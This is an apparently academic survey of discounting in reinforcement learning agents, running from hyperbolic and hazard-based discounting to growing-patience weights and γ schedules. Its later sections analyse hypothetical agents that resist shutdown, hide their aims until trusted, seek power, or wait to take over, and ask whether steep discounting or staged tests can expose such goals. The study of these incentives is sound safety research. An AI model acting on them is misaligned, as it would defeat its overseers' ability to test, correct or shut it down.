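|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 32 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 24 | 32 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 17.60 | 32 |
| 99 | 1/100 | 16.16 | 32 |

The economist Halevy (2005) makes the same point in *Diminishing Impatience*, observing that Sozou's agent is less sensitive to delays further in the future but still makes time-consistent choices. Halevy separates the chance of survival from pure time preference, which is how the agent would discount without risk. An agent that updates its beliefs correctly is time-consistent exactly when its pure time preference is exponential, whatever pattern the hazard follows. A designer could therefore combine a constant γ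 with a hyperbolic survival curve without causing preference reversals.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2005), in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting*, go further and argue that Sozou's model predicts the opposite of a preference reversal. As time passes without the payoffs disappearing, the agent lowers its estimate of the hazard and should become even more willing to wait. This holds if the two payments can disappear separately at the same unknown rate, because two survivals are stronger evidence than one. The updated k is then 1/3 on Tuesday, and the 30 is worth 22.5. But if one event would remove both payments, as the agent's death would, the agent is exactly as willing to wait as before, because the 30 is worth 1.25 times as much as the 16 on both days.

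Some of the confusion arises because "hyperbolic discounting" has two uses, which Dasgupta and Maskin distinguish. One describes how people make different choices, and the other describes how they make the same choice at different times. In Fedus and colleagues' example of the first use, many people would take $1 million today over $1.1 million tomorrow, but would choose $1.1 million in 366 days over $1 million in 365. An unknown risk that the promise will be broken explains this pattern, but not why someone would switch to the $1 million when day 365 arrives, because by then the promise has held for a year.

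Much of the evidence on human discounting fits either account. Halevy noted in 2005 that every experiment he knew of had tested people at a single point in time, so the results could not show whether those people would later change their minds.

### When resetting could be right

An agent should return to its original k when it faces a new hazard. Halevy gives the example of a new acquaintance, with whom one is more likely to lose touch in the first week than in a week a year later. The survival of one friendship is little evidence about the next, so the agent should start again from the original k with each new person. Fedus and colleagues likewise draw a new hazard at the start of each episode (one complete run of a task). In that setting, the agent should reset k between episodes but still update it within each one.

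*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* accounts for the agent's survival so far in the value function by dividing each survival probability by the probability of having survived to the current time. An agent that instead restarts the discount 1/(1+kt) from t = 0 at every step of an episode uses the right weights only at the first step.

Drawing a new hazard every day does not justify the Tuesday reversal either. If the agent knows that each morning brings a new hazard from Sozou's prior with mean 1, it has a 1/2 chance of surviving each day, whatever happened before, so its weights fall exponentially (1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on). On Monday the payments are worth 16/2 = 8 and 30/4 = 7.5, so the agent already prefers the 16. On Tuesday they are worth 16 and 15, so it keeps to its plan. It would reverse only if it had not expected the new draw.

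An agent that is uncertain about the discount rate itself may average several exponential rates, and the average also falls with delay. But survival gives no information about which time preference is correct, so the agent has no reason to update. Halevy reports that such averaging, which the economist Martin Weitzman used, leads to inconsistent choices. An engineer who mixes several values of γ should therefore decide whether they represent possible hazards or possible preferences. If they represent preferences, tying the mixed weights to fixed dates would avoid reversals, but Sozou's argument does not justify this.

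### Payoffs that may come early

Dasgupta and Maskin offer another explanation for preference reversals, in which the agent is uncertain when a payoff will arrive and is right to change its mind. For example, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush, and crows may eat the fruit first. The blackberries contain more calories but will probably ripen later, though either crop may ripen early.

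At first, the chance of early ripening favors the blackberries, because the bird could get the larger meal sooner and spend less time exposed to the crows. That chance shrinks as time passes without ripe fruit. This reduces the value of waiting for the blackberries more than for the raspberries, because the blackberries' payoff is larger, and the bird may eventually switch to the raspberries.

Suppose the raspberries are worth 100 and should ripen on day 10, and the blackberries are worth 150 and should ripen on day 20. Each crop has a 4% chance of ripening on any earlier day, and the crows arrive at a constant rate of 0.1 a day. Dasgupta and Maskin's formula gives the following values if no fruit has yet ripened or disappeared.

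| Day | Raspberries | Blackberries | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.4 | 55.9 | Blackberries |
| 5 | 65.2 | 66.6 | Blackberries |
| 6 | 70.3 | 69.2 | Raspberries |

The bird would not want to prevent itself from switching, because the switch raises its expected payoff. If neither fruit could ripen early, the raspberries would be better from the start, with a value of 36.8 against 20.3 (13.5 × 1.5) for the alternative. The result also depends on when each fruit could ripen. If only the raspberries could ripen early for some period, waiting through it without fruit would make them less attractive.

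Dasgupta and Maskin suggest that evolution gave animals an urge to switch rewards, which suits typical conditions. An animal can see how large a payoff is and roughly when it should come, but not how likely it is to come early. In a laboratory where food arrives exactly on schedule, the same urge leads the animal to give up a better reward.

Dasgupta and Maskin find support in experiments by Rachlin and Green and by Ainslie, in which pigeons chose between a small early meal and a larger late one. The pigeons could change their choice later unless they first pecked a key that disabled switching. Few pecked this key often in early rounds, and those that later used it regularly were mostly birds that had often switched to the smaller meal. This pattern is consistent with an animal learning to restrain an urge when conditions are unusual, though Dasgupta and Maskin had these experiments in mind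 when they proposed their model.

A trained agent could develop a similar habit. If its training tasks often give rewards early, it may learn to abandon a task after a period without reward. That policy would work in training but could fail in a project whose benefits arrive on a fixed date.

### Patient agents with poor foresight

Choices can look hyperbolic even when the agent does not discount at all. Gabaix and Laibson (2022), in *Myopia and Discounting*, describe an agent that values all dates equally but predicts how good a future reward will be by running a mental simulation, which is right on average but noisier the further away the reward is. The agent combines the result with its prior belief about rewards of that kind.

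Let μ be the average reward in the prior and σ² its variance, and let the variance of the noise be ατ times σ², where τ is the delay. If the simulation gives the value s, the agent's best estimate is

μ + (s − μ)/(1 + ατ).

When μ is zero, the average estimate of a reward is its true value multiplied by 1/(1+ατ). This is hyperbolic discounting with α in place of k. The agent is cautious about its noisy forecasts and gives less weight to forecasts of more distant rewards.

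With α = 1, the average estimates of the payments of 16 and 30 are 8 and 10 on Monday, then 16 and 15 on Tuesday. The typical agent reverses its preference exactly as the hyperbolic agent does. But it would not pay to commit itself on Monday, because it expects to have better information on Tuesday. It reverses because its foresight is poor, and with perfect foresight it would choose the 30 on both days.

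The effect of noise depends on the agent's prior average. If the agent knows that payments of this kind average 23, its Tuesday estimate of the 30 is 23 + 7/2 = 26.5, and it waits. Noise makes an agent appear impatient when its prior average is close to zero compared with the reward.

Poor foresight can also hide distant harm. In an earlier version of the paper, Gabaix and Laibson (2017) give the example of a driver approaching a pothole. Avoiding it would mean a loss of 2, and hitting it would mean a loss of 4. But most potholes are minor and this one is hard to see from a distance, so the driver estimates the loss from hitting it at only 1.3 on average and keeps going. A lower discount rate would not help, since the driver already gives the future full weight.

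Gabaix and Laibson cite evidence that better understanding makes people and animals more patient. Blanchard and Hayden found that monkeys appeared to discount rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task but very little in a foraging task with the same timing. Imas, Kuhn and Mironova found that people given an extra hour to decide how to divide a task over time had a measured discount rate 16 percentage points lower. These results suggest that measured discount rates partly reflect forecasting error, though they do not rule out true impatience.

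For this reason, Gabaix and Laibson hold that the discounting in their model has no normative force. Copying it into an artificial agent as if it were a preference would be a mistake. If the agent already shrinks its uncertain forecasts towards a sensible prior, adding a hyperbolic weight would count the same uncertainty twice.

### Growth rates and the size of the hazard

Whether an agent should wait also depends on how quickly the reward grows. Under Tannira and Bettencourt's general rule for a single payoff, the agent should wait while the reward grows faster than the discount rate and collect it when the two rates are equal. If a reward starts at zero and grows by the same amount each day, its proportional growth rate on day t is 1/t, so an agent with a constant discount rate of 5% a day should collect on day 20.

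The answer changes when the hazard is uncertain. With Sozou's prior and an initial average hazard of 5% a day, the updated rate on day t is 1/(20 + t). This is always below 1/t, so the agent never collects. It is time-consistent but gets nothing, like the undiscounted agent that waits forever for a slightly larger reward. With a gamma prior of the same mean and n = 2, the updated rate is 1/(20 + t/2), and the agent collects on day 40. A small change in the probability the agent assigns to a near-zero hazard can therefore determine whether it ever collects.

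Hazards also have to be large enough to explain the impatience that researchers measure. Tannira and Bettencourt report that mortality alone predicts discount rates one to two orders of magnitude below those observed in humans and animals. For example, a 1% yearly chance of dying justifies discounting by about 1% a year, but measured rates can be 10% or more. Broken promises and other losses may add to the hazard, but we can't tell how much from the shape of the discount curve.

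Tannira and Bettencourt think that much of the gap comes from how rewards grow. Waiting has opportunity costs, and people close to subsistence may be unable to postpone consumption. Risk aversion can have a similar effect. In their model, volatility σ lowers the effective growth rate by ησ²/2, where η measures risk aversion. If an investment grows by 6% a year, with volatility of 20% and η = 2, its effective growth rate is 2%. A person with a discount rate of 3% would refuse to wait, and an observer who ignored the risk would infer a rate above 6%.

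An engineer who takes k from human choices and treats it as a hazard could therefore overstate the risk many times over. Tannira and Bettencourt also say they did not derive the extra weight on the present that quasi-hyperbolic discounting describes, so their account does not explain that part of human impatience.

### The hazards of an artificial agent

An artificial agent also faces hazards, since people may switch it off, retrain it or replace it. Any of these could end its stream of rewards, so Sozou's argument seems to apply. Tannira and Bettencourt list how agents estimate hazards from experience as an open question for artificial agents that act over long horizons.

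Operators may be able to remove much of the uncertainty about the hazard by recording shutdowns. If many copies of an agent share one constant hazard, each recorded shutdown raises n by 1 in the gamma formula. After 99 shutdowns, an agent that began with Sozou's prior has n = 100. With an average hazard of 1% a day, the agent gives a reward 100 days away a weight of 0.370, almost the same as the exponential weight of 0.368. Hyperbolic weights remain useful if hazards differ widely between deployments and the agent cannot tell which kind of deployment it is in.

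The hazard may also rise with age, because newer models make replacement more likely. Human mortality also rises with age after childhood. Halevy shows that a person's estimated hazard can still fall if surviving provides enough evidence of good health to outweigh the effect of aging. The same could be true of a software agent, but an agent with a known retirement date has no such reason to grow more patient as the date approaches.

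An agent might also be able to lower its own hazard, for example by delaying its shutdown. Fedus and colleagues model the hazard as outside the agent's control. With steady rewards, cutting the hazard from 1% to 0.1% a day raises the expected total reward tenfold. An agent that treats shutdown as an event it can influence therefore has a reason to resist it, whereas a fixed discount weight gives the agent no such reason.

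An agent may be wrong to discount its principals' interests by its own chance of survival, even if it estimates that chance accurately. Suppose an agent plans flood defenses for a city and has a 50% chance of being replaced each year. If it discounts by its chance of survival, it gives a flood ten years away less than a thousandth of the weight of a flood today. But replacing the agent does not make the later flood less likely or less harmful to the city's residents. For them, the relevant hazard is the chance that the defenses will fail or no longer be needed.

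## The case for an agent that grows more patient with age

An agent that updates on its own survival ends up with discount weights fixed by date, and it grows more patient the longer it survives. Hutter recommends weights of this kind for reasons unrelated to hazards, giving the reward at step t the weight t^(−β), with β above 1. Because the agent never resets these weights, it can grow more patient without abandoning its earlier plans.

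### A horizon that keeps pace with age

To find the effective horizon h, within which half of the remaining weight lies, start with the total weight from step t onwards. It is close to an integral:

t^(−β) + (t+1)^(−β) + (t+2)^(−β) + … ≈ t^(1−β)/(β−1).

The weight from step t + h onwards is the same expression with t + h in place of t. It is half as large when (t+h)^(1−β) = ½ · t^(1−β), which gives

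h ≈ t · (2^(1/(β−1)) − 1).

With β = 2, the bracketed term equals 1, so the agent looks ahead as many steps as it has already taken. Under exponential discounting, the horizon stays the same at every age.

| Weight of the reward at step t | Horizon at step 10 | At step 1,000 | At step 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99^t | 69 | 69 | 69 |
| t^(−3) | about 4 | about 414 | about 414,000 |
| t^(−2) | about 10 | about 1,000 | about 1 million |
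| t^(−1.5) | about 30 | about 3,000 | about 3 million |
| 1/(t · ln² t) | about 100 | about 1 million | about 1 trillion |

The horizon is very sensitive to β when β is close to 1. Lamont and colleagues gave their simulated planner β = 1.01, which makes the horizon about 10³⁰ times the agent's age, so the agent is far-sighted from the first step. The weights also have a long tail. With β = 2, a horizon of the stricter kind used in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, set to cover 99% of the remaining weight, is 99 times the agent's age.

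Hutter likes these weights partly because they don't require the designer to choose a time scale in advance, such as the 69 steps that γ = 0.99 implies.

The designer still has to decide when the step counter starts, and must then leave it running. If operators restart it after a million steps, the weight of the next reward relative to the present one falls from 0.999998 to 0.25, and the agent abandons its long-term plans.

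### What growing patience is good for

An agent with a fixed horizon can settle for a poor option and never learn that a better one exists. Suppose it chooses between two levers at every step. Lever A always gives a reward of 0.5. Lever B gives either 1 every time or nothing every time, and the agent assigns a 1% probability to the first case. One pull of B reveals which case is true. Compared with pulling A, a failed trial loses 0.5 once, while a successful one gains 0.5 at that step and every later one. Trying B is worthwhile only if the weights the agent places on present and future rewards add up to more than 99 times the weight it places on the present reward alone.

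For an exponential agent, that ratio is 1/(1−γ). An agent with γ = 0.99 has a ratio of 100 and tries B immediately, while one with γ = 0.98 has a ratio of 50 and never tries B, however long it lives. With the date-based weights 1/(t(t+1)), which also give a horizon equal to the agent's age, the ratio is t + 1. It passes 99 at step 99, but the agent does better to wait until about step 196 before pulling B, because the loss from a failed trial shrinks relative to everything that follows. Even if the chance of the good case were one in a million, the agent would pull B at about step two million.

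Hutter states that in problems like this, for any γ below 1, even an agent that reasons perfectly about its uncertainty can get stuck with the worse lever. With the weights 1/t², an agent can learn to do as well in the long run as one that knew the environment from the start, in a broad class of environments where it can recover from its mistakes. Hutter observes that the real world is not like that, since someone who loses an arm does not get it back.

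Growing patience also brings the agent's objective close to its average reward over a long life. For example, if rewards come in lengthening runs (a single 1, two 0s, three 1s, four 0s and so on), the average reward approaches 1/2. With exponential discounting, the value of the agent's future rewards, scaled so that a constant reward of 1 has value 1, never converges. Once the runs are much longer than the agent's horizon, this value is close to 1 at the start of each run of 1s and close to 0 at the start of each run of 0s. With the weights 1/(t(t+1)), the agent's horizon grows fast enough to cover more and more runs, so the scaled value also approaches 1/2.

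Hutter proves that under power-law weights, the scaled value converges if and only if the average reward does, and to the same limit. This result suits principals who care about average performance and do not know how long they will run the agent. But rewards in any finite initial period do not affect the long-run average, so an agent could waste its first million steps without lowering it.

Another argument is that a young agent has seen little of its environment, and long plans built on a poor model go wrong. François-Lavet and colleagues cite work by Jiang and others showing that, when data are scarce, an agent can find a better policy by planning with a shorter horizon than the one its designers will judge it by. As data accumulate, longer plans become useful. This is a reason for a young agent to plan over shorter horizons, but not to care less about the distant future. It could value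 the future highly while recognizing that it cannot yet predict it.

An agent that cares less about the future early on can lose reward, because information is most useful then. In the lever example, an agent that will live for 200 steps should try B at the first step, which raises its expected total reward by about 0.5. Trying B at step 196 lowers the total by about 0.5, because almost no time remains to benefit. If the agent will live for 10,000 steps, waiting until step 196 loses only 2% of the gain.

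Irreversible harm is a more serious problem. If one step is a day and β = 2, an agent on its first day gives a harm ten years away less than a ten-millionth of the weight of the same harm today. This fraction rises to about 0.05 after 1,000 days and about 0.54 after 10,000 days. The agent could therefore do lasting damage in its first weeks that it would have avoided when older. Starting the clock at 1,000 instead of 1 would prevent this, but the designer would then have to choose a time scale after all.

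### When each step has its own γ

Raising an exponential agent's γ as it ages makes the agent time-inconsistent, though it might seem a simpler way to make the agent more patient. With γ = 1/3, a young agent gives the reward at step 101 a third of the weight of the reward at step 100. If its γ has risen to 0.98 by step 100, it will instead give the later reward 98% of the weight of the earlier one.

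*Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* studies agents of this kind. A Markov decision process is the standard model of an environment in which the current situation and the chosen action determine the probabilities of what comes next. The paper treats the agent as a series of players, one per step. The player at step t chooses only that step's action and discounts all later rewards by its own constant factor g(t).

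For example, an agent may choose between a reward of 100 at step 3 and a reward of 110 at step 4. With a discount factor of 0.95, it prefers to wait, since 0.95 × 110 = 104.5. With a factor of 0.75, it values the later reward at only 82.5 and takes the 100. In the paper's version, the agent's factor starts at 0.95 and drops to 0.75, so it gives up the larger reward it had planned to wait for. An agent that grows more patient does the reverse, waiting for the 110 after first planning to take the 100.

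If an agent grows more patient with age, its young self may foresee the change and act to prevent it. In another of the paper's examples, the first player has a discount factor of 0.1 and all later players have 0.8. With a constant factor of 0.1, the agent would stay where it is, and with a constant 0.8 it would move to a second situation, though the move itself brings no reward. The first player knows that if it stays, the next player will make that move. So it takes an immediate reward of 4 and goes to a third situation, which gives a reward of 3 at every later step. Using its own discount factor, it values this option at about 4.33. The agent would not have gone there with either factor held constant, and the impatient first self has steered its more patient successors away from what they would have chosen.

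This outcome is an equilibrium policy. Lattimore and Hutter had proved that such a policy always exists, but their proof gives no method for finding one. The 2023 paper supplies a method for when the discount factor approaches a limit. The difference in value between two given policies is a ratio of polynomials in γ, so unless the policies are equivalent, it can be zero at only finitely many values of γ. Unless different policies tie for best at the limit, every player after some step T prefers the same policy. The planner fixes that policy from T onwards, then works backwards, choosing the best action for each earlier player in turn.

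Finding an equilibrium can still take an enormous amount of computation. The paper proves that deciding whether some equilibrium starts with a given action is EXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable in exponential time. This holds even if γ changes only once, upwards or downwards. If γ is constant, a planner can find the best policy in polynomial time. The problem is hard because γ can change at a very late step whose number is short to write down. One million takes only 20 binary digits, but working back from step one million means passing through a million players. This difficulty disappears if the change comes at a small, fixed step.

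A designer can also accept an approximate equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a small amount ε by deviating. One exists whenever the discount factor γ converges, and the time needed to compute it depends largely on how quickly γ converges. Date-based weights avoid the game because they keep the agent's preferences consistent over time.

### Raising γ during training

François-Lavet and colleagues took the idea for their training schedule from the marshmallow experiment, in which children could have one treat now or two if they waited. Children get better at waiting between about ages three and five, and François-Lavet's team thought it plausible that following immediate desires first is a good way to develop abilities.

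Apart from the gains on Q-bert and Seaquest, their schedule had modest effects after 20 million steps. The average score rose from 846 to 996 on Enduro and from 8,699 to 9,741 on Beam Rider, and fell from 363 to 356 on Breakout. They also ran the agents for 50 million steps, with and without a learning rate (the size of each correction to the network) that started at twice the usual level and then decreased.

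| Game | Constant γ | Rising γ | Rising γ, falling learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 6,150 | 6,016 | 16,124 |
| Q-bert | 12,958 | 13,997 | 14,996 |
| Breakout | 401 | 389 | 423 |
| Enduro | 817 | 929 | 1,129 |
| Beam Rider | 9,606 | 10,677 | 12,473 |
| Space Invaders | 1,976 | 1,954 | 2,750 |

By then the rising γ alone was ahead in three games and slightly behind in the other three. Its lead on Q-bert had shrunk from 64% to 8%, so it seems to have sped up learning more than it improved the final result. Combining the rising γ with a falling learning rate won in all six games, but no runs paired the falling learning rate with a constant γ, so we can't tell how much the rising γ contributed.

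A low γ also hurts training by reducing exploration. On Seaquest, François-Lavet and colleagues saw an agent get stuck at a low score without discovering parts of the game. It escaped only when they made it take more random actions.

Later systems combine the schedule with many other techniques. In *Bigger, Better, Faster*, γ rises over the first 10,000 updates after each periodic reset of the network, so the horizon grows from 23 steps to 231 repeatedly during a single training run. Removing the schedule lowered the agent's scores. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, ranks the rising γ seventh in importance among the agent's ten main techniques, well below the larger network.

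Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, still used the rising γ schedule when they combined five copies of this network. On 26 Atari games, with about two hours of play in each, the ensemble scored 0.96 and the single network 0.84, where 1 is average human performance. Both used the schedule, so the comparison does not test whether it helps.

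The reason for raising γ on a schedule also still holds. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) trained an agent to adjust another algorithm's settings while it runs, and compared five constant values of γ. With one form of reward, the highest values, 0.9998 and 1, were among the most reliable for three of the four problem sizes. With another, the agent learned best at the default of 0.99. Higher values helped with long-range planning but made learning less stable, and raising γ gradually is one way to get some of the planning benefit while keeping some of the stability.

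Other researchers are replacing the fixed schedule with a γ that depends on the situation. *AdaGamma* (2026) learns a separate discount factor for each state, and adds a training objective because learning γ naively causes problems. The method gave positive results in a four-week trial at JD Logistics, a delivery company. Unlike a schedule that ends with training, this kind of discount factor remains part of the objective the agent has learned to pursue.

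Each change of γ gives the network a new objective, which can change which policy is best. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a path with rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, which is worth 50γ − 50γ². Suppose the alternative gives a reward of 5 immediately. At γ = 0.05, the path is worth 2.4, so the agent avoids it. At γ = 0.5, it is worth 12.5, so the agent takes it. At γ = 0.95, it is worth 2.4 again, so the agent returns to the alternative. A schedule that moves through these values makes the network learn to take the path and then unlearn it.

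γ stops changing when training ends. The finished agent acts on the values it learned for the last γ, and if it learned them well, it behaves like any exponential agent, with a fixed horizon and no preference reversals. It may still show the effects of its short-sighted phase, as on Seaquest, where early habits limited what the agent saw. If developers let γ keep rising while the agent keeps learning after deployment, it becomes the inconsistent agent with a different discount factor at each step.

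### Early tests and later patience

The horizon formula implies a difficulty in testing an agent whose horizon grows, which Hutter does not discuss. With β = 2, an agent that has run for 1,000 steps in testing looks about 1,000 steps ahead, and after a million steps in use it looks about a million ahead. It is then far more patient than it was when developers tested it, even though nobody has changed its weights and it has not broken any plans.

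Suppose an agent sets prices for a shop and earns reward for profit. It can sell at a loss until a rival closes and then charge more, which costs 1 now and brings in 10 after 10,000 steps. At step 1,000, the later profit has (1,000/11,000)² times the weight of an immediate one, so the 10 is worth 0.08 and the agent declines. From step 4,625 onwards, the later profit is worth more than 1, and the agent will take the opportunity if it arises. At step one million, it is worth 9.8. If the shop's owners would object to ruining the rival but the reward does not reflect this, they can learn little from a clean record over 1,000 steps. An exponential agent with γ = 0.999 would decline at any age, and one with γ = 0.9999 would accept from the start, during testing.

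The best reply is that developers know the schedule in advance, so they can set a copy's step counter to one million and see how it behaves in a simulation. They can also repeat the tests each time the agent's age doubles, so that its horizon only doubles between tests. Ten doublings take its age from 1,000 steps to just over a million.

This works best for a planner that calculates its actions from explicit weights. A neural network trained only with step counts up to 1,000 may respond unpredictably to a count of one million, regardless of the formula. The simulation must also include the distant payoffs. Unless the pricing agent can learn or foresee that the rival would close, it won't reveal itself by selling at a loss on the first day.

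Developers who doubt their simulations can cap the agent's patience instead. They could use the weights t^(−2) up to step 1,000 and exponential weights with γ = 0.998 after that. These weights are still fixed by date, so the agent stays time-consistent, and its horizon never exceeds about 350 steps, but it is no longer guaranteed to eventually try every promising lever.

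## The case for short-sighted agents as a safety measure

Developers can cap an agent's patience so low that it cares about little beyond the next few steps. The argument for doing this is that the behavior people most fear from a capable agent is rewarded late. An agent that gathers money or computing power works now for what it can do afterwards. An agent that resists shutdown protects only its future rewards, and one that hides its aims until its operators trust it gives up reward today for more later. If later rewards carry almost no weight, none of this is worthwhile, even for an agent with bad goals.

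Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 at every step and can block its own shutdown by giving up 2 immediately. If it is shut down, it loses all its later rewards, which are worth γ/(1−γ) to it now. That is 99 if γ = 0.99, so it blocks the shutdown, but only 1 if γ = 0.5, so it doesn't. A hyperbolic agent with k = 1 also gives the next reward a weight of 1/2, but its next ten rewards together are worth 2.02, so it blocks the shutdown if it expects to run for at least ten more steps. For short-sightedness to make an agent safe, the weights have to keep falling quickly after the next step.

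### A test with paperclips

Steep discounting could help developers expose bad goals during testing. Suppose a paperclip-making AI in a test environment could steal resources to make 10 extra paperclips. If it declines, the developers can't tell whether their precautions worked. The AI may have reasoned that they would switch it off for stealing, but that if they trusted it, it could take over the world a week later and turn the Earth into 6×10²⁷ paperclips.

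One proposal is to give the AI a discount rate of 35% an hour. Over a week, or 168 hours, this reduces the weight of the later prize to 0.65¹⁶⁸, or about 4×10⁻³². The prize is then worth about 2×10⁻⁴ paperclips to the AI, so it takes the 10 paperclips now and reveals itself.

The proposal covers only exponential discounting, so the figures here for a hyperbolic agent are a separate calculation. With k ≈ 0.54 per hour, a hyperbolic agent also discounts a reward by 35% over the first hour. But it discounts a prize a week away by a factor of only about 91. The prize is still worth 6.6×10²⁵ paperclips to it, so it waits and passes the test. It would wait even if the prize were 10²⁷ hours away, which is far longer than the age of the universe. The developers would have to raise k above 3.6×10²⁴ per hour to make it take the 10 paperclips instead.

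Even with exponential discounting, the safety margin is narrower than the tiny number suggests. The AI takes the 10 only if the prize is more than about 143 hours away, so an AI that could take over in five days (120 hours) would wait for the prize. A steeper discount rate helps, but to deter a takeover that could happen within a day, the AI would have to discount rewards by more than 92% per hour. Developers therefore need to know how fast the AI could take over, which is hard to judge if it is more capable than they are.

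The developers could also make reward grow with the base-10 logarithm of the number of paperclips, so that 10 paperclips would be worth 1 and 6×10²⁷ would be worth about 27.8. The exponential AI would take the 10 unless the prize was less than eight hours away. The hyperbolic AI would also take the 10, since 27.8 divided by 91 is about 0.3, which is less than 1. Much of the incentive to wait comes from reward growing in proportion to the number of paperclips, so developers can reduce that incentive without making the AI so short-sighted.

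### Shutdown and the discount factor

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) prove a link between shutdown avoidance and γ in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They assume that training gives an agent a goal, represented as a reward function, which may differ from the one its developers used. The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the agent's choices in training were optimal. In the video game CoinRun, for example, an agent earned reward for reaching a coin that was always at the end of the level, so both "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were compatible with its training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

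The agent then meets a situation that never came up in training, where one action shuts it down and the others keep it running. Let a be the reward its goal assigns to shutdown, which it collects once. Let b be the reward of some other new state that it can revisit repeatedly. The discounted visit count V is the expected number of visits to that state, where a visit at the first step counts as 1, at the second as γ, at the third as γ² and so on. Since no reward is negative, heading for that state is worth at least bV.

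If V is above 1 and the agent prefers shutdown, a must be larger than b. Swapping the two rewards makes shutdown worth b and the other state worth at least aV, so the agent stays on. With a = 10, b = 2 and V = 4, the agent first compares 10 with 8 and shuts down. After the swap, it compares 2 with 40 and stays on. If V were 0.5, the swap might not change its choice. With a = 10 and b = 9, the agent would compare 10 with 4.5 before the swap and 9 with 5 after, and shut down both times.

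The swapped goal is still compatible with training, because neither state appeared in training and the agent can't get back from the new situation to states that did. If n states meet the condition, every goal that favors shutdown has n swapped versions that favor staying on, and no two goals share a swapped version. So at least n/(n+1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown. That is half if n is 1, 90% if n is 9 and 99% if n is 99.

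A higher γ brings more distant states above the threshold, which raises n. The table gives the γ an agent needs if it reaches the state at a given step and stays there. The last two columns extend the condition to hyperbolic weights. Krakovna and Kramar consider only a constant γ, so this extension is an inference from the argument.

| Agent reaches the state at step | γ must exceed | Steps the agent must run, k = 1 | Steps the agent must run, k = 10 |
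|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.824 | 26 | about 190,000 |
| 100 | 0.966 | 270 | about 2.2 million |
| 1,000 | 0.995 | 2,717 | about 22 million |

The sum of hyperbolic weights grows without bound, so an agent with any k meets the condition if it runs for long enough. This holds even if the agent returns to the state only every few steps. An exponential agent with γ = 0.5 never counts a state that it reaches at step 10, however long it runs. But the number of steps a hyperbolic agent needs grows roughly as eᵏ. With k = 20 and a state at step 10, it needs more than four billion, so a very impatient hyperbolic agent may be safe in practice. The inference also assumes that the agent expects to keep to its plan. An agent that foresees that it will change its mind might not count on returning to the state.

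The first row of the table weakens the case for myopia, because a neighboring state where the agent can stay meets the condition at any positive γ. If the agent has 99 such neighbors, 99% of goals favor avoiding shutdown even at γ = 0.01. Lowering γ removes only the distant alternatives, and at γ = 0.65, states up to three steps away still meet the condition.

Krakovna and Kramar would like to see work that relaxes their assumptions. Besides a high γ and an entirely new situation, they assume that the agent learns a goal at all, that training picks it at random from the compatible set, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that rewards are never negative. If the agent received a negative reward for every step it kept running, shutdown would be the best choice under many more goals.

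The swap argument also depends on the agent collecting the shutdown reward only once. If the agent kept collecting it at every later step, shutdown would have a visit count of 1/(1−γ). No other state can exceed that count, and only a neighboring state where the agent stays can equal it. So for every γ below 1, the swap would no longer guarantee that the agent avoids shutdown to reach a distant state.

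### Power at low and high γ

Krakovna and Kramar build on *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), which defines the power of a state as the average return an optimal agent can get from it, over many possible reward functions. The paper scales this average so that it doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. A shutdown state then has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, because the agent has to stay there. A state from which the agent can settle in either the shutdown state or one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

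These figures are the same for every γ, but the scaling hides how much the agent would pay for the extra power. Without it, the second state's advantage over shutdown is

γ/(1−γ) × (2/3 − 1/2).

This comes to 0.0017 at γ = 0.01, 0.17 at γ = 0.5 and 16.5 at γ = 0.99. A short-sighted agent with random goals still tends to prefer keeping its options open, but a very small immediate reward for accepting shutdown is usually enough to change its choice. The small size of that reward is a better argument for myopia than the count of goals.

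At γ = 0, the agent moves to the neighboring state with the highest reward. Turner and colleagues note that if the rewards are independent draws from the same distribution, any two neighboring states are equally likely to be the better one. With nine neighbors besides shutdown, the agent shuts down only about one time in ten. It usually avoids shutdown even though it places no value on survival, so developers also need to give shutdown a high enough reward at the moment of choice.

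Turner and colleagues' most widely applicable results on shutdown concern an agent with γ = 1, which maximizes its average reward over an endless run. In Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, while a living player can still reach thousands of other lasting outcomes. Most reward functions therefore make it optimal to stay alive, including ones unrelated to the game's score. Turner and colleagues also prove results for every γ, but these require one part of the environment to contain an exact copy of the options in another. They conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents with γ near 1 tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

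Impatience may also change the kind of power an agent seeks. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) suggests that greedy agents might gather short-term power and patient ones long-term power. When power is measured at γ = 0, the neighboring state with the most power is the one that leads to the most other states in one step, even if all of them are dead ends.

### Doubts about counting goals

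*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that these theorems fall well short of showing that AI systems would try to disempower humanity. Power may be useful to an agent for many goals, but that doesn't mean the agent would take it regardless of the harm to others. Most people have uses for money, but few would rob a bank even if they could get away with it.

Thorstad also doubts that counting goals can predict behavior. Take an agent that values shutdown at 3 and every other outcome at 2 or less. Most ways of rearranging those values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on its actual values, which favor shutdown. The rearrangements matter only if training could easily have produced them. For example, Thorstad says that someone who helps an old lady across the street could not easily have valued robbing her instead.

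This objection applies directly to Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that training picks a goal at random. They restrict the goals to those that fit the agent's training, but they let the rewards of unseen states be swapped freely. Thorstad expects capable systems to apply what they learn to new situations more sensibly. For example, he reports that the language model GPT-4o refused, in conversation, to give people tumors to speed up cancer research. An answer in conversation is weak evidence about the goals a system would act on, but Krakovna and Kramar offer no evidence that training picks goals at random.

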